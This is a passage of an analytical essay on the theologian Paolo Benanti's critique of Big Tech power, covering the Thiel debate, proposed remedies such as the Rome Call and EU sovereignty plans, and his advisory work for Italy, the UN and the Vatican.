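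The subtitle of Benanti's essay, about whether one must burn Thiel, plays on Simone de Beauvoir's essay about the Marquis de Sade, and the journal's illustration adapts Man Ray's imaginary portrait of Sade. Thiel replied very briefly in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, written with Sam Wolfe for First Things. Fortune (2026) was discussing the piece by mid-July. In it, Thiel mentions a priest "who had not attended the talk" and who wondered publicly about burning him at the stake. He concedes that the heresy was political, then moves on to Pope Benedict XVI. The remark about attendance hardly matters, since Benanti was writing about Thiel's published ideas before the first Rome lecture.

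A more substantial defence appears in Lisander's *L'occidentalismo apocalittico di Peter Thiel*. Its author places Thiel with Augustine, who believed that human nature is fallen, and against a progressive Catholicism that thinks it essentially good. On this reading Thiel's pessimism is closer to Christian tradition than his critics allow, and the Church needs a serious dispute about it. But if everyone is fallen, so are the people who run Palantir, and original sin becomes a good reason to put checks on them. Veith, who certainly isn't a progressive, agrees with Benanti that Thiel is a heretic. (He opposes burning him, on principle.)

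Other critics of Thiel think that Benanti takes him too seriously as a thinker. A contributor to *Homo Mimeticus* (2026) objects that men like Thiel are investors who want profit and technological dominance and have no interest in academic debate. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, call Thiel's theology a "marketing cover-up" for privatising electronic intelligence. Their best evidence is a paper that Thiel presented in 2004, about a year after he co-founded Palantir. In it he recommended Echelon, a secret intelligence network, over the United Nations with its "interminable and inconclusive parliamentary debates". That passage fits Benanti's reading equally well, because Thiel may have sincerely preferred secrecy to debate while also having surveillance software to sell. Parliaments can act without knowing which motive came first. Bove reports that in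 March Italian lawmakers asked for more transparency about their government's dealings with Palantir.

The weakest step in Benanti's essay is its conclusion that institutions which accept Palantir's technology implicitly adopt Thiel's view of society as "a mimetic mass incapable of self-government". A hospital can buy software to manage its beds without sharing that view. An article defending Palantir in the Italian magazine Startmag adds that the company follows European data-protection rules and leaves the data under its clients' control. This answers the worry that Palantir might keep the data, but it doesn't help someone facing deportation when the client is ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech*, a dossier by Italian scientists, cites a $30 million contract under which Palantir supplies ICE with a system called ImmigrationOS.

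### The remedies

Benanti ends the May column by saying that democracy needs institutions that can carry out their role of balance and control. It also needs jurists who resist extending the language of rights to legal persons, including companies, and citizens who can recognise, behind the promise of digital emancipation, a power that avoids public accountability.

Two more remedies concern design. In the February article on the monitoring state, Benanti wrote that the link between being connected and being watched is a structural feature of digital systems rather than a side effect. If he is right, punishing abuses afterwards will not be enough, and engineers would have to design connection itself to resist data capture. The second remedy is what he calls algor-ethics, building ethical limits into algorithms. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system could pass doubtful cases to a person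 instead of deciding them.

The advice to jurists is the most specific of these and the riskiest. Newspapers, trade unions and churches are legal persons too. If judges refused rights to all legal persons, a government could censor the company that publishes Il Sole 24 Ore while leaving its journalists free to speak as private individuals. Benanti doesn't propose a narrower rule in the column, but he would presumably accept one that protects what a company publishes in its own name and allows regulation of how it ranks or removes what other people publish.

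Benanti also does not say which institutions he means or what powers they lack. He leaves open whether governments should build their own computing capacity, favour European cloud companies, break up dominant firms or support open models. These policies can conflict. Open-weight models give users an alternative to renting from a few American companies, but no regulator can recall a model once it has been widely downloaded. Such models could therefore reduce the concentration he complains about while adding to the decentralisation he warns about.

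Others have been more specific. The Gruppo 2003 scientists want frontier AI to become a common infrastructure, with public computing, open data and public investment over several years. Rikap (2025), in *A progressive roadmap for expanding European digital sovereignty*, goes further and proposes a complete public alternative, with data centres, a marketplace for computing services, open-source models and platforms, and a research agency loosely modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Public bodies would buy digital services only through this system, which would guarantee it customers. Representatives of states, unions and civil society would govern its models and basic platforms.

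Rikap includes the marketplace because a start-up that rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google then sells its product through the same company's cloud. A public data centre replaces only the rented computing. She also thinks that purely decentralised projects such as Gaia-X, a European plan to link many providers' data infrastructure, can't replace the big clouds, because they are less convenient and demand more skill from users. This gives practical support to Benanti's suspicion of the word "decentralisation".

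Rikap's plan has its own danger, which Benanti's idea of the monitoring state makes easy to see. A government that owned the servers, the marketplace and the main platforms would be well placed to watch the people who used them. Rikap says governance must prevent state surveillance, but her plan depends on the new governing bodies being strong enough to refuse a minister.

### The Tech Sovereignty Package

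The European Commission presented its own digital sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, four weeks after Benanti's column. Shortly before, Ceci (2026) reported in *L'Ue cerca la sovranità digitale* that the Commission had postponed the package three times and wanted both to harmonise recent digital laws and to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a regulation "for strengthening Europe's cloud and AI ecosystem", according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The package also covers semiconductors and open-source software, and one of its main goals is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

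The Commission is specific about points that Benanti leaves vague, but it mostly addresses how Europe can depend less on foreign suppliers, while he asks how citizens can hold the suppliers to account. European courts and regulators would find a European cloud company easier to deal with, but its users might still have no say in how it ranked, priced or withdrew its services.

*The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, published by Project Syndicate, argues that the package is unlikely to achieve even its own aim. The article welcomes the investment but says that it does nothing about market concentration. As long as the three big American cloud companies dominate in Europe, most of the value from new data centres would flow to the United States. Successful European start-ups might not stay European either. Big Tech companies bought nearly 100 AI start-ups between 2010 and 2023,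 including the British laboratory DeepMind, whose sale to Google in 2014 many in Britain regret.

This is a strong criticism of the package, but a slightly weaker one of the EU as a whole, which has the Digital Markets Act and its merger rules to deal with dominant companies. The Commission could use them to stop the next company like DeepMind from being sold. Benanti's call for institutions that actually exercise their powers of control is relevant here. Europe already has many of the powers, but it is unclear whether it will use them against American companies while Washington objects.

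### The Rome Call

Algor-ethics is the one remedy that Benanti has helped put into practice. He helped design the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed on 28 February 2020. The signatories promised to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The pledge is voluntary and provides for no inspector, no penalty and no redress for people harmed by a signatory's system.

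Facial recognition offers a rough test of the pledge, because the Call singled it out as a technology with a high risk to human rights. In June 2020, less than four months after the signing, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed its use. In the same week Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system for a year. All three companies were responding to the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Public pressure explains all three decisions, though the pledge may have made the decision easier inside IBM and Microsoft.

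Such a pledge is hard to reconcile with what Benanti demanded in May 2026. He complained then of power that avoids public accountability, and a company that interprets its own promise and judges its own compliance is accountable mainly to itself. Algor-ethics alone has a similar weakness, because the designers who build the limits into a model also decide what those limits are. Benanti's objection to large language models was that a few private companies set their parameters. Companies can also cite a pledge to persuade a parliament that it needn't legislate.

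There is still a good case for engaging the companies. The EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force only in August 2024. In the meantime, engineers made many decisions that no official saw, so someone had to talk to them. A company may also find it easier to accept a costly limit if its rivals accept it at the same time. And the signatories asked for new forms of regulation in the Call, so they weren't offering it as a substitute for law. Benanti can consistently defend it as a first step, provided that public institutions follow it with regulation.

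That step is possible because regulators can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking their own privacy policies, arguing that this deceived customers. It could do so because those policies made definite statements about what would happen to people's data. A promise to be impartial is much less specific, so it would be harder to enforce.

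## How far does the argument show in his work for Italy, the United Nations and the Vatican?

Benanti, who calls for stronger public institutions, has advised several of them. None of his posts has given him the power to bind a company or a government. In Italy and at the United Nations he worked on committees, whose conclusions do not necessarily reflect his own views.

### The Italian commission

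The Italian government set up a commission on AI and information in autumn 2023, within the Prime Minister's department for information and publishing. Its first chairman was Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister then aged 85, and Benanti replaced him in January 2024. L'Indipendente (2024) described the commission as essentially a think tank, and noted that it did not answer to the department for digital transformation, though readers might have expected it to.

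Benanti soon spoke to the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the state broadcaster. The official record of the Parlamento italiano (2024) dates the hearing to 18 January. According to Agenzia Vista, he warned that there could be newsrooms without journalists, and said that the technology giants do not currently follow the logic of publishers. He thought it would be hard to deal with companies so large and international, and that much depended on what Europe decided in the AI Act. In a later talk, Benanti, in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell’AI*, called journalism essential to the civic processes that allow democracy to exist. He quoted the Washington Post's slogan about democracy dying in darkness. (The paper adopted it in 2017, when Jeff Bezos already owned it, so the example also illustrates who now pays for journalism.)

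The commission's own proposals are more technical. In early 2024 the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione asked parliament, in its *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, to require AI developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they use for training. The AI Act, then nearly final, required only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. A publisher might learn from such a summary that a developer had used a large news archive, but not whether its own articles were in it. A register would let the publisher check, and then sue or sell a licence. Some of the work behind the proposals predates Benanti's involvement, since the commission heard publishers, journalists' organisations, Google, Meta and Microsoft between November 2023 and January 2024.

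This would let outsiders partly see the processes that generate information, which Benanti believes a few companies now control. The commission also wanted to extend the duty to deployers, the businesses that use an AI system built by someone else. That looks impractical, because a small firm that rents a model rarely knows what went into it.

To show where information comes from, the commission suggested marking what people write, because detecting what machines write is much harder. A journalist would sign an article digitally with a time stamp, probably on a blockchain, and any reader could check it as they would a banknote. The commission had its own report stamped this way. A signature helps to assign responsibility because it shows who published something and when. However, a newspaper can still sign a false story, and a bystander's genuine phone video would have no signature.

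The commission was gentler with the platforms. It proposed asking them to adopt effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video before elections. It proposed only to monitor developments on payment to publishers, partly because an Italian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Italy's existing rules on fair compensation were lawful. It called for vigilance over competition, especially for advertising revenue, and recommended partnerships between publishers and technology companies, citing existing ones with Google, IBM and Meta. Its report does not use Benanti's language about domination, and gives the impression that the main problem was publishers losing money and control of their archives.

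### What Italy's AI law requires

Italy's AI law, no. 132 of 23 September 2025, contains no register of training content. The commission had said that none of its measures could work without a national authority or agency for AI. The law gave that role to two existing government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. People worried about state monitoring might have preferred a regulator more independent of ministers.

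The magazine Creatori di Futuro found one resemblance between the bill and the commission's work. The bill allowed developers to mine text and data for training unless the rights holder had opted out, and the commission had also promoted the opt-out. This is not evidence that the commission influenced the bill, because the EU had already put that rule in its 2019 copyright directive, and Italy adopted it in 2021. Benanti told the magazine that a commission's work is "prepolitical".

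The law's provision on digital sovereignty is in Article 5. When public bodies buy AI systems, their purchasing platforms should favour suppliers that store and process strategic data in data centres in Italy, with backup and recovery there too. They should also favour models whose developers are open about how they trained them. Both are preferences, subject to competition law. The Senate had approved a requirement to install public AI systems on servers in Italy, but the Chamber of Deputies removed it.

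Even the strict version would have determined only where the servers stand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run data centres in Italy. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. American sanctions would also bind Microsoft in Milan much as they bound Expedia over a hotel room in France. Keeping servers in Italy therefore provides some digital sovereignty, since Italian police can enter the building, but it doesn't stop American sanctions from cutting people off from services, as they did Guillou.

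### The United Nations body

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. He asked it for recommendations on the international governance of AI. Benanti was one of 39 members, all serving in a personal capacity.

Several members worked for the companies that any such governance would restrain. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet, as one of the two chairs. The others included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft (Business Standard's *United Nations creates 39-member advisory body to address AI governance*). They knew the technology well, which the body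 needed, but Manyika still worked for Google-Alphabet while serving in a personal capacity.

In their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members nevertheless wrote that the "concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector cannot be justified". They also warned against leaving governance to a few developers "or the countries that host them", which covers the US government as well as Silicon Valley companies. Both passages fit Benanti's argument, but neither is evidence of his influence, because the report rests on a majority consensus and its preface makes clear that no member need endorse every point.

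On computing capacity, the members reported that none of the world's top 100 high-performance clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. A footnote weakens this finding considerably, since most of those clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give newer and better figures in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They report that in July 2026 a UN scientific panel put the American share of computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including Europe. But Benanti's complaint is about owners, and these figures are shares by country that count government laboratories and private companies alike.

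The members also looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in Africa. The choice of initiatives explains some of the gap, since three came from the G7, the G20 and the OECD, which most countries don't belong to. But much of the drafting happens in these groups, and a country that joins later usually has to accept or refuse a finished text.

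### A floor under the divide

To help these countries, the advisory body proposed a network of centres offering trainers, computing time and data to researchers who lacked them. It also proposed a global fund to pay for shared computing, with contributions in money or in kind from governments and companies. The members thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get, and wanted only to put "a floor under the AI divide".

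Suppose a university in Nairobi got enough computing time this way to adapt an open model to Swahili medical records. That would be well worth doing, but it would not reduce the largest companies' share. If a cloud company had donated the time, the university might well become its paying customer later. The proposal therefore addresses exclusion by letting more people use the infrastructure, but Benanti also asks who owns it and who can switch it off.

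The body's terms of reference invited it to consider a new international agency for AI. Its members decided not to recommend one, but added that an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

The General Assembly acted on two of their other recommendations by creating an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The United Nations (2026) traces the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, and to a later Assembly resolution. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states.

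The 40-member panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has a three-year remit and has presented its first report, while the dialogue, as of August 2026, had a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a Brookings discussion thought the Geneva meeting had given governments of the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talk there too abstract. In consultations before the meeting, governments had ranked capacity-building first, but most other groups had chosen safety.

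Capacity was also one of the four priorities Guterres set out in Geneva, along with safety, red lines and transparency (IISD). At the launch of the panel's report, he promised proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity, according to a United Nations transcript. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to secure the funding.

Benanti is a former member of the UN advisory body, which has finished its work. Guterres could have extended it beyond its first year, but the UN now describes it in the past tense. Gaggi still listed Benanti as a member in June 2026, and so did a blogger's notice reproduced on Laterza's page for *La nuova logica del dominio*.

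### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conflict between capital and labour. An encyclical is a letter in which the pope teaches Catholics, and it does not legally bind companies.

Leo's view of private control of AI is close to Benanti's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he argues forcefully for regulation, as Francis did, but goes further by calling for a moral reassessment of powerful platforms and of the concentration of computing resources among private corporations and billionaires. A billionaire co-founder of Anthropic took part in the launch, and critics complained that the Vatican was tacitly endorsing the company. As with the UN body, an executive's presence did not keep criticism of corporate power out of the text. It is harder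 to know whether companies mind such criticism when it carries no penalty.

The similarity doesn't show that Benanti contributed to the encyclical. The Vatican had already raised the concentration of AI in a few powerful companies in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. The blogger's notice says Benanti contributed to the Vatican's thinking on that note, which is second-hand evidence of influence under Francis. Both the notice and Gaggi, writing weeks after the encyclical, call him an adviser to Francis, but neither mentions such a role under Leo or a seat on the Vatican's new commission on AI. Leo established the commission, which brings together seven Vatican institutions, the day after signing the encyclical (RealClearReligion's *Pope Leo and the ‘Babel Syndrome’* (2026)).

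Benanti did comment publicly on the encyclical, in *What the Tech Gods Should Learn From the Church*, which the Wall Street Journal published on 29 May. He argued that AI is changing how billions of people receive and evaluate information, and that this gives the Church a new mission, "teaching people what deserves to be believed" (quoted in Laterza's notice). He thought the "tech gods" could learn from the Church about moral authority, responsibility and discerning what is true and good.

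This addresses the danger he described with Maffettone, that people stop judging for themselves, but it does nothing about ownership. It is also in tension with his fear that a few institutions will decide what counts as knowledge, since the Church kept an Index of Forbidden Books until 1966 and the public does not elect the pope. Benanti could fairly reply that Catholics today can ignore the Pope without losing their bank cards. But teaching people *how* to decide what deserves belief would be safer than teaching them what to believe, and the phrase in the Journal could cover both.

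### Can advice be enough?

*How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), an essay in Public Books, says that Leo made his case "with words and words alone". The Italian commission and the UN body have also relied on words alone. Words have had some effect. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, found that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months later. However, endorsing it commits Gates to very little, and I would not expect Microsoft to sell a data centre as a result.

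The best case for advice comes from finance. In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It issues recommendations, its members review one another, and it publishes a list of countries with weak controls. The UN advisory body cited it as proof that soft law can create real costs for those who ignore it. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The task force imposes no fines, but banks become wary of the countries it lists, much as European banks did of the sanctioned judges.

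Similarly, an expert body could rate AI developers on how much they disclose about their training data, using a register like the one the Italian commission proposed. Public buyers could then prefer developers with better ratings. Italian purchasing platforms already have a legal basis for this, because Article 5 favours models with transparent training. The expert body would not need binding powers if it were credible and some large customers took its ratings into account.

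The difficulty is that the most powerful governments backed the task force and mostly put pressure on weaker ones, whereas here the pressure would fall on companies from the United States and China. The US government sent a working-level official to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, and the chairs of the scientific panel have declined to make any policy recommendations for fear of politicising its evidence. Ratings would not have helped Guillou either, since he needed a supplier outside the US government's reach or a European law protecting companies that refused to comply.
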